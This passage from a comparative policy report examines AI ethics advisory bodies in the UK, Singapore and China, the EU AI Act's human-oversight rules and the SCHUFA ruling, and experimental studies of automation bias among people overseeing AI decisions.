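In November 2021, the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the Centre had helped to develop. Public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool, explaining what it is for, how it works and how it affects decisions, and the records go into a public repository. The Centre's influence is easier to establish here than that of most ethics bodies, because it recommended publication and then worked on the standard for doing it.

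Official accounts differ on when the standard became mandatory. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *Public Sector* (2025) that departments and arm's-length public bodies have had to comply since February 2024. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the year as 2025. The government introduced the duty in phases, which probably explains the difference. In May 2024 another minister, Saqib Bhatti, said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC. In February 2026, Murray's *Government Departments* (2026) still described a "phased mandatory rollout".

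The standard is mandatory under government policy, but the recommendation has not become binding law, so ministers could narrow or end the duty without a vote in Parliament. The records describe tools rather than individual cases. A benefits claimant might learn from one that a department uses software to look for fraud, but the standard gives the claimant no right to an explanation of their own case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will provide such a right for most listed high-risk uses.

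By April 2026 public bodies had published 125 records, and more were in progress, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government had also met a target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and relied on departments to identify their own tools. Outsiders have no easy way to discover a tool that a department overlooked.

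The standard covers fewer organisations than the Centre wanted. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Public Sector* that it is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. It is therefore not mandatory for police forces or local councils, although policing and local government were two of the four sectors in the Centre's review. The other two, recruitment and financial services, consist mostly of private companies, which the Centre's recommendation did not cover, so the requirement applies to very little of what the Centre studied.

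### The end of the advisory board

The board last met on 5 September 2023, with Whittingdale listed in the minutes as a guest (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The board closed four days later without a public announcement, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*.

Viscount Camrose (2023), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, gave Parliament the government's reasons that October. The members' fixed terms had ended, and the Centre would now draw on a wider pool of experts within its own department, which had been the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) since a move earlier that year. The end of their terms explains why these members left but not why the government appointed no successors. Expertise from inside the department also doesn't replace the outside advice the board provided. Computer Weekly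 described the new pool as one of external experts, but Camrose did not describe it that way in his answer.

Natalie Cramp, head of the data company Profusion, called the decision to close the board "deeply disappointing" and took it as evidence that the government had no coherent strategy for data and AI (Horton, 2023, *Government sacking independent AI advisors*). Horton also wrote that the board was meant to oversee the responsible use of AI in public bodies. That overstates its role, since the board had only advised the Centre, and the government had given up on making the Centre independent two years earlier. Even so, when the board closed, officials lost regular meetings with a group of named outsiders, and the public lost the minutes of those meetings.

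Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and The Record reported a broader criticism that the government was concentrating on headline-grabbing fears about humanity's survival. By contrast, the board had dealt with current uses of AI in Britain, such as predicting welfare fraud.

### A separate institute for advanced models

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the time of the November 2023 summit, less than two months after the board closed. The institute developed from a taskforce on advanced AI that the government had created earlier that year. Like the Centre, it was part of DSIT and began without a statutory basis.

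The institute employs technical specialists to test the most capable models, for example to see whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers have given it access to models voluntarily, sometimes before release. This work takes engineers, computing power and the companies' cooperation. A part-time board of experts could not do it, so the government had good reason to create a new body.

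This testing does not replace ethical advice, however. Testers can measure how often a model makes mistakes when it assesses benefit claims, but they cannot test whether an office should rank claimants by suspicion at all, or what it owes to those it wrongly suspects. Advising on such questions had been the Centre's job, but the Centre was now shrinking while the government's institution for technical questions grew.

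At first the two bodies' subjects overlapped, because the government wanted the institute to examine social harms such as bias as well as extreme risks. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute but said its work "won't change". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* did not include bias among the institute's main areas, which it listed as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

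### Where the Centre's work went

The Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February 2024. The UK government (2024) said the new name highlighted the unit's role in developing tools for the responsible adoption of AI, to support economic growth. Murray (2025) confirmed in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the remit stayed the same. The new name no longer mentioned ethics, and it probably described the Centre's work since 2021 fairly.

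Less than a year later the government broke the unit up. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains where its work went within DSIT:

- The Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, took over public-sector AI and algorithmic transparency.
- The AI Opportunities Unit took over work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are trustworthy.
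- The Digital Inclusion team took over research into public attitudes.

The government argued that specialists in responsible technology should work close to the people introducing it. They can then influence a project while it is still easy to change, which an outside council can rarely do. But the specialists also answer to managers who want the project to succeed.

The government has had some trouble explaining what became of the unit. On 20 October 2025, Murray told Parliament that its key areas were now part of several teams, including the Government Digital Service. In a second answer the next day, Murray said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service. The unit had about 33 full-time staff in spring 2024, and Murray did not say in the second answer how many people now do the same work.

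In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government dissolved DSIT too. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Government Digital Service moves to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Centre began in an earlier department of the same name. The Cabinet Office takes over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. If the transparency standard stays with the Government Digital Service, the department that asks for transparency records will be separate from the Cabinet Office, which will promote AI in public services. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), also from the Cabinet Office, announced that the AI Security Institute moves to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

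### A new advisory panel

The government again receives some outside advice. The terms of reference in the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) describe an informal, unpaid group that gives non-binding advice for an initial term of one year. Members spend one or two hours a month on it. They can examine government AI projects in detail, but departments do not have to submit projects for review.

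The Government Digital Service's Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met on 2 March 2026, almost two and a half years after the Centre's board closed. Its members, listed on the *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* page, include people from the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group and Mumsnet, as well as Neil Lawrence, the last interim chair of the Centre's board.

Jeni Tennison, who chairs the panel, described its early work that June in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). The panel had begun advising teams working on AI tutoring and on Gov Voice, an AI tool for use across public services. Tennison reported that public bodies find it hard to test chatbots, especially when they have no set of questions and good answers to compare the output with. A private company might get away with a disclaimer, but people who follow wrong advice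 from a public service can come to harm and may stop trusting the service.

Tennison said the panel "is not a governance body" and cannot certify that public bodies use AI responsibly. It is a pilot, due to publish an independent report at the end of its first term. Its remit covers only the government's own AI, so it could not repeat the Centre's work on how employers hire or how banks decide on loans.

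## Advisory and ethics review bodies in Singapore and China

In 2018, the same year Britain created its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Singapore created an advisory council on AI to help write voluntary guidance for companies. China also has a national advisory body but relies mainly on ethics review committees.

### Singapore's Advisory Council

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital sector, announced the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in June 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), IMDA wrote that discussions with companies, consumers and academics would help it support Singapore "as a hub for AI development and innovation".

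IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the 11 members the government presented that August. V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, chaired the council. Eight of the other ten worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, the bank DBS and the state-owned investor Temasek. IMDA wrote that the members also included advocates of social and consumer interests, but none of the listed posts is at a consumer organisation. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, by contrast, had a seat for the consumer federation as well as one for industry.

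The council was to help IMDA discuss ethics with companies, consumers and investors, and help the government develop standards and voluntary codes. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) had already written a discussion paper to frame the council's deliberations. IMDA itself acts as the PDPC under the data protection law. IMDA's *Inaugural Meeting of the Advisory Council* lists reviewing regulations "for an AI-conducive business environment" as one of the aims.

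The PDPC released the first Model AI Governance Framework in Davos on 23 January 2019, less than five months after IMDA had announced the council's full membership. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), states that the PDPC proposed it "with advice from the Advisory Council". This directly links the council to the framework, though the PDPC did not identify which parts came from the council. The PDPC also thanked Google, Microsoft, DBS and Temasek, among others, for their feedback, so these companies could influence the text both through the council and through their own comments.

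### How the framework decides on human involvement

The framework is meant for organisations that use AI on a large scale. It asks them to weigh their commercial objectives, such as lower costs, against the risks of using AI, and to choose between three levels of human involvement:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person makes each decision, such as a doctor who uses the system to find possible diagnoses.
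- Human-over-the-loop: a person supervises the system and can take over. DBS chose this for the AI it uses against money laundering, as Computer Weekly reported.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: nobody oversees the individual decisions, and nobody can override them.

To choose a level, a company places its own system on a matrix of the probability and severity of harm. The Data Ethics Commission combined the same two factors in its measure of criticality, but it wanted lawmakers to attach legal duties to the result. In Singapore, the result affects only how closely the company's staff supervise the system.

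The PDPC illustrated the method with an online shop that wants to automate its recommendations of food products. The harm is recommending something the customer doesn't need. Its severity is low, because customers still decide what to buy. Its probability could be high or low, depending on how good the software is, but the low severity means the shop can automate the recommendations without human oversight either way. The shop should then review this choice regularly.

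The result depends heavily on how the shop defines harm. If the software recommends a nut bar to a customer with a nut allergy who doesn't read the label, the harm is rare but possibly fatal. That puts the system in the high-severity, low-probability part of the matrix, for which the PDPC did not specify a level of human involvement. It said only that, for safety-critical systems, it would be prudent to ensure that a person can take control or that the system can shut down safely. An allergen filter would probably help the customer more than a supervisor, but the matrix covers only human involvement, so the shop would have to look elsewhere for such measures.

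Companies may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If each check took ten seconds, Grab would need over 800 people working at once. Partly for this reason, and partly because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone's life, Grab left people out of the loop. But drivers can lose income when the software keeps giving them worse trips, and a company that assesses each decision separately could miss small losses that may become serious over a year.

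The framework has no legal force of its own, and following it does not exempt a company from any law. Companies have an incentive to follow it because it can help them show that they handle data responsibly under the data protection act. The PDPC advised companies to consider alternatives to AI if the costs of using it ethically would exceed the expected benefits.

### Generative AI and agents

Singapore's separate framework for generative AI, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), covers much more than a single company's decisions. It calls for faster investment in research on aligning models with human intentions, cooperation between safety institutes in different countries, and training for workers. Much of this work falls to governments and researchers, so the framework is less of a manual than its predecessor.

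On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents, which plan and act by themselves for a user. The digital ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as an extension of the 2020 framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and having end users take responsibility.

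The 2020 matrix fits agents poorly, because a single agent can take actions with very different risks. An agent that books business trips might compare flights, write to hotels and pay with the company's card. Comparing flights needs no supervision, but the company may want a person to approve every payment, or prevent the agent from paying. Limiting an agent's powers in advance also works when it acts too fast for anyone to follow.

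The agent framework is voluntary too. But organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others, as the law firm publisher Conventus Law pointed out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026).

### China's national ethics commission

China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, like the oldest European councils, originated in biology. A Communist Party committee on reform approved the plan for it on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019). Research Professional News reported that the decision followed a Chinese scientist's announcement of the first gene-edited babies.

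In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy that gave the commission a powerful formal role. The commission was to guide and coordinate the national system of ethics governance, draw up a list of high-risk research and receive regular reports from ministries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the policy, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

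A year later it lost much of this role. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (CSET, 2023) changed it from a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council to an expert committee under the Party's new Central Science and Technology Commission.

The official notices on two sets of rules fit this change. The ethics commission had examined and passed the rules for life-science and medical research in February 2023, shortly before the reform. When the National Health Commission and nine other bodies issued general ethics review measures that September, they cited only the agreement of the Party's science commission in their notice. Under these measures, the science ministry should listen to the ethics commission's advice on important matters, and it publishes the list of high-risk research. The ethics commission is now closer to a European advisory council than it was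 in 2022, except that it works under the leadership of a political party.

### The review measures and the AI-specific rules

The general measures of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology and its partners took effect on 1 December 2023. They cover research on people and animals, as well as other work with ethical risks. Seven kinds of research need a second review by outside experts, and three of these concern AI:

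- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks

The industry ministry and other bodies then drafted separate measures for AI. CSET translated the August 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). In its introduction, CSET described the committees' task as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". That is CSET's interpretation, and the final text refers more neutrally to public order.

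Ten departments adopted the final measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and the industry ministry announced them on 3 April. The measures have 37 articles, took effect on the day of issue and still have "trial" in their title. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation, which allows a comparison with the general measures. The general measures still apply where the AI measures have no rule of their own.

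| | General measures (2023) | AI measures (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that make a review necessary | Life and health, environment, public order, sustainable development | The same, plus human dignity |
| Human control | Algorithms and models must be controllable | Reviewers must consider whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system |
| Second review by experts | Seven kinds of research | The three kinds that concern AI |
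| Who publishes the list | Science ministry | Industry and science ministries |
| Organisations without a committee | Use another organisation's committee | Use an ethics service centre |

The service centres are meant to make compliance easier, especially for small companies. According to China Electronics News, the government also wants to lower these companies' costs.

Geopolitechs' commentary on the rules describes two requirements that do not appear in the articles it translates: companies must submit proof of ethical review when they register their algorithms, and humans must be able to override the software that directs delivery and ride-hailing drivers. The articles do require reviewers to consider whether developers have taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation", the kind of harm that Grab's assessment could overlook.

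### A highly autonomous system under review

Suppose a private company in Shenzhen wants to develop software that sets hospital patients' insulin doses without a nurse's approval. The system is highly autonomous and a mistake could kill someone, so it probably belongs on the list. If the software only suggested a dose to the nurse, the company might need just the ordinary review. The measures do not define "highly autonomous", so people could disagree about whether the term applies when nurses formally approve every dose but hardly ever change one.

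The procedure would run as follows:

1. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee, explaining how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the company will test the system and what it will do in an emergency.
2. At least five committee members, including experts in AI, ethics and law, meet and decide within 30 days, or longer in complex cases.
3. If they approve the project, the company applies to the provincial authorities for the second review. State-owned companies under the central government apply to a ministry instead.
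4. The authorities convene a panel with at least five leading experts in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. The panel checks whether the committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably. It needs a two-thirds majority, and the company should hear back within 30 days.
5. The company's committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion, and the company registers the project on a national platform.
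6. The committee checks the project at least every six months. If the risks change significantly, both reviews start again.

The expert panel can effectively veto listed research, because the general measures make it a violation to carry out such research before it has passed both reviews. The wording of the fifth step could wrongly suggest that the committee may ignore the experts.

The panel is independent of the company but not of the government, which chooses its members. Under the general measures, it must also consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, so an expert who thinks a project is risky might still approve it because China needs the technology.

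An AI project may not need the second review, by experts, if the government already requires registration or approval under its rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and checks ethics as part of that process. Many systems that can influence public opinion fall under those rules, so this could exempt much of the list's second category. The insulin software would be less likely to qualify.

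### What is known about enforcement

Both sets of Chinese measures refer to penalties in other laws, such as those on data security and scientific progress, and contain no fines of their own. The 2022 policy adds sanctions such as stopping a project, recovering its funding and excluding the people responsible from government-funded research. These sanctions are serious for a university professor, but losing public grants matters much less to a technology company that pays for its own research.

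Organisations must report each year on their committees' work and on listed projects, but the reports go to a government platform, and the measures do not require anyone to publish the decisions. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing how many AI projects the committees refuse, how often the expert panels overrule them, or whether companies that skip the review face any consequences. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones to work out how to apply the AI measures, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

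Singapore's framework imposes no enforceable duty. The minister responsible wrote in the 2020 edition that a diverse range of organisations had adopted its practices. Companies assess themselves with a guide that IMDA and the PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum, so the number of companies using the framework would not show how carefully they apply its matrix.

### Trust, public order and dignity

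Singapore justifies AI ethics mainly by the need for trust, which it expects to help companies use and sell AI. This is a good reason to deal with risks that customers know about, but a weaker reason to deal with harm that nobody notices, because unnoticed harm doesn't reduce confidence in a company. Singapore's framework partly makes up for this with a principle that people's well-being and safety should be primary considerations in the design and use of AI.

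Human dignity appears in an annex to the 2020 framework, among principles that companies may adopt "where relevant and desired". Under the same heading, the PDPC included the idea that it can be necessary to weigh harm to an individual against the greater good. German constitutional law forbids such weighing where dignity is at stake, as the Federal Constitutional Court held in its ruling on hijacked aircraft.

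China gives dignity a more prominent place. The 2022 policy requires researchers to respect it and prohibits work that harms it, and the AI measures name it first among the risks that make a review necessary. But the measures do not give dignity priority. Public order comes next in the same list, and reviewers must assess whether a project's risks and benefits are reasonably balanced. China's constitution also declares citizens' personal dignity inviolable, but Chinese courts cannot do what the German court did and strike down a statute for violating it.

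The difference would matter for software that tracks the mood of everyone in a neighbourhood to predict unrest. Germany's Data Ethics Commission considered the total monitoring of a person incompatible with dignity, whatever its benefits. A Chinese ethics committee would probably have to review the software too, but it could count public order as a benefit. The 2022 policy also ties research ethics to the Party's leadership and to China's technological self-reliance, neither of which gives individuals much protection against the state.

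Chinese texts require more human control over AI than Singapore's do. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the science ministry published in 2021, state that people have the right to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. Singapore accepts systems that nobody can override if the likely harm is small. The Chinese AI measures apply part of the 2021 norms by having reviewers check whether a system's users can control it. The users of the neighbourhood software would be officials, so it could pass this part of the review even if the people it tracks had no control over it.

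## Which ideas of dignity and human control became binding law

China's AI measures make risks to human dignity a reason for ethics review, but they let reviewers weigh dignity against public order. The word "dignity" in a legal text therefore shows that the idea became law only if the text forbids something.

### Dignity in preambles and in prohibitions

The weakest way for a law to adopt the idea of dignity is to mention it in a statement of purpose or in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no duties. Some rules go further and require someone to take dignity into account. The strongest rules forbid a specific act because it violates dignity.

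| Case | Dignity in binding rules on AI and data | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (driving law) | Cars may not weight lives by personal characteristics | Specific prohibition |
| EU AI Act | Recitals cite dignity in support of bans, many of them conditional | Between recital and prohibition |
| China | Reviewers must consider risks to dignity | Duty to consider |
| Denmark | The reporting duty does not mention it | None |
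| France | No rule traceable to the digital ethics committees | None so far |
| United Kingdom | No rule traceable to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | None |
| Singapore | Only in an annex to voluntary guidance | None |

Germany's accident rule is the only one of these ideas that clearly became binding law, and it covers a situation that may almost never occur.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article of general principles in the AI Act that would have required companies to make their best efforts to develop AI that respects human dignity. A few months later, the negotiators moved most of this text to recital 27, which describes the principles as non-binding.

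The eight original bans do not use the word "dignity", although the recitals give it as a reason for some of them, including the ban on social scoring. That ban applies if the resulting treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, or if it disadvantages people in an unrelated area of life. If a town scores parents on unpaid parking fines and puts those with low scores at the end of the queue for nursery places, the ban probably applies, because parking has nothing to do with nurseries. If the town scores them on unpaid nursery fees instead, a court has to decide whether losing a place is proportionate to the debt. The German object formula, which forbids treating a person as a mere object, allows no such weighing once a court has found a violation. The Act's strictest ban, on indiscriminately collecting facial images, has no exceptions, but lawmakers justified it in the recital by privacy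 and the feeling of mass surveillance, not by dignity.

Gstrein (2022), in *European AI Regulation*, asked whether the EU was putting its influence on global standards ahead of human dignity. Many observers had expected a law centred on human rights, like the GDPR, and were surprised that the Commission's draft concentrated on harmonised rules for the single market. The final Act partly answers this criticism by adding more bans and requiring some users to assess the impact on fundamental rights. But it still mostly treats rights as something a product may put at risk. Article 14, for example, requires oversight that will "prevent or minimise" risks to fundamental rights. A company can sensibly try to make violations of dignity less likely, but it cannot treat a few violations a year as acceptable, as a manufacturer might treat minor injuries.

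### Which kind of control Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

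- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The human control that became binding law is mainly supervision with power to intervene. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and oversight, the article requires that a human be able to override the system but not that one be present. A life insurer could let software set every premium without an employee looking at each case, provided a trained employee can monitor the software and stop it.

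Only Article 14(5) requires a person to take part in each case. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the requirement does not apply where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most damage.

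Article 14 largely omits responsibility after the fact, which the Act addresses through logging and the right to an explanation. Article 26 covers the organisational side by requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The German Ethics Council wanted every technical process to end with a person who is both able and obliged to take responsibility. Article 14 addresses the ability, but it does not oblige an overseer to examine a particular output, and it does not specify who is responsible for a bad output that everyone let through.

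### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from individual decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

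An obvious way around this is to have a person sign off on the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but, citing trade secrets, refused to disclose all the factors and their weights. It argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the actual decisions.

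The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough that the word can include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If a lender draws strongly on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

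The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, and another refuses 60 because its staff also read payslips. The score plays a determining role at the first bank, but this is doubtful at the second. The agency calculates the score the same way for both, so its legal position may depend on how the banks use it.

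The Court accepted the Data Ethics Commission's analysis of algorithm-driven decisions, knowingly or not. But the commission had wanted to replace Article 22's prohibition with more flexible rules, and the Court instead extended the prohibition to more cases.

Satisfying Article 14 does not guarantee compliance with Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them every power to override, and still be making automated decisions if the score determines the outcome in practice. Article 14 concerns how companies design and organise oversight, whereas the Court looked at the entire process of granting a loan. Conversely, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, someone who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgement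 is not an overseer. A well-prepared supervisor who steps in only when necessary may protect people better.

### Where the wording came from

The best-documented source of Article 14 is the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, six months before Germany's Data Ethics Commission delivered its opinion. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The accompanying checklist includes questions about whether developers have a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether they have taken precautions against over-reliance. Article 14 contains both ideas, and recital 27 of the Act refers to the guidelines by name. The evidence that any national ethics body influenced the Act is weaker.

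European safety law has long required emergency stops on machinery, so a stop button is not a very distinctive idea. The Commission modelled the Act on product safety law, and its officials could have taken the button from there.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies issued its statement on AI earlier still, in March 2018. The statement put human dignity first among its principles and called for meaningful human control. The High-Level Expert Group acknowledged building on this work. Christiane Woopen belonged to both the European Group on Ethics and the Data Ethics Commission, so some ideas in the AI Act that look German may have reached the German commission from the European one.

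Data protection law is another likely source. Article 22 of the GDPR took over a rule from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which resembled a French law of 1978. That law followed a report by an expert commission on computing and civil liberties, appointed by the French government. A national commission may have helped start the European tradition of limiting automated decisions, four decades before governments began appointing commissions on AI. But Article 14, with its monitoring and safe halts, has much more in common with machine safety than with the right to contest a decision.

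The shared constitutional tradition explains the references to dignity quite well, because the EU's Charter already protects it, but not why a law would name a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They found little explanation in the legislative history. The clause was already in the April 2021 draft, and the fullest account of the problem they found is in a European Parliament opinion that refers to experiments. Psychologists had studied automation bias for decades, starting with pilots, so an official could have learned about it from many sources.

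A national body can be credited with the German accident rule, because the government attributed the rule to its commission in writing. For Article 14, national bodies can be credited at most with supporting an idea that the European Commission's own experts had already developed. The German Ethics Council and the French pilot committee published in 2023, too late to have inspired the clause on automation bias or the article as a whole.

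### Experiments on human oversight

Ethics bodies wanted people to be able to correct machines. Several experiments have tested whether people do.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for interviews in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs of similar quality, then picked three candidates. They chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral. When a simulated AI favoured one racial group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference. When participants took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13% more often.

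The candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and participants had no real job at stake. Both facts limit what we can infer about recruiters from the 90% figure. Better recruiters would still face the problem that each choice can be defensible on its own, while the discrimination becomes visible only when somebody counts many choices. An overseer who looks at one application at a time cannot notice it.

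The European Commission's own research centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

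The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) found that professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the advice. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The AI's discrimination still affected their choices. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The study, which comes from the European Commission, the institution that proposed Article 14, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

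Training is the usual remedy for automation bias, and a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 tested doctors who were already trained. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If all of that loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with a sometimes faulty assistant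 do worse than doctors working without one.

Experience protected against wrong AI suggestions more than it did in the hiring study, but not enough to prevent a large drop in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

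### The case for oversight

Defenders of oversight can point out that many experiments do not resemble real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did a task from their own job. Other studies of this kind did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Several of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge matters they neither knew nor cared about, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The Pakistani trial and the mammogram study are harder to dismiss because they tested doctors on medical cases, but their AI was wrong unusually often, in half of the cases and in 12 of 40 respectively.

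Field research also gives a more favourable picture of what people add. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, describes a role for staff in handling special cases that do not fit the automated process. HIIG, the Berlin institute that published the research, reported that bank employees often intervene in decisions, for example by helping applicants avoid input errors and passing some applications on to risk analysts. An experiment that shows participants a finished recommendation leaves out this work.

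Another reply is that oversight has purposes beyond catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, adds empathy and accountability, since a machine cannot be liable. The German Ethics Council hoped for something similar from conversations between officials and claimants. But it makes little sense to hold overseers accountable for results they cannot influence. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns organisations against using overseers as someone to blame when a system fails, and calls for giving them enough time to review decisions.

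The most constructive defence of human oversight is that it has to be designed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an interdisciplinary framework, argues that its success depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A hypothetical example shows how much design can matter. Suppose software assesses 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who reviews them all corrects 60% of the mistakes, which is 30, but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct results, which adds 38 mistakes and raises the total to 58. Now suppose the overseer reviews only the 100 cases the software rates as least certain, and these contain 30 of the mistakes. At the same rates, the overseer corrects 18 and adds about three, which lowers the total to about 35. The other 900 cases still contain 20 mistakes that the overseer never sees, so somebody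 also has to check a sample of those cases.

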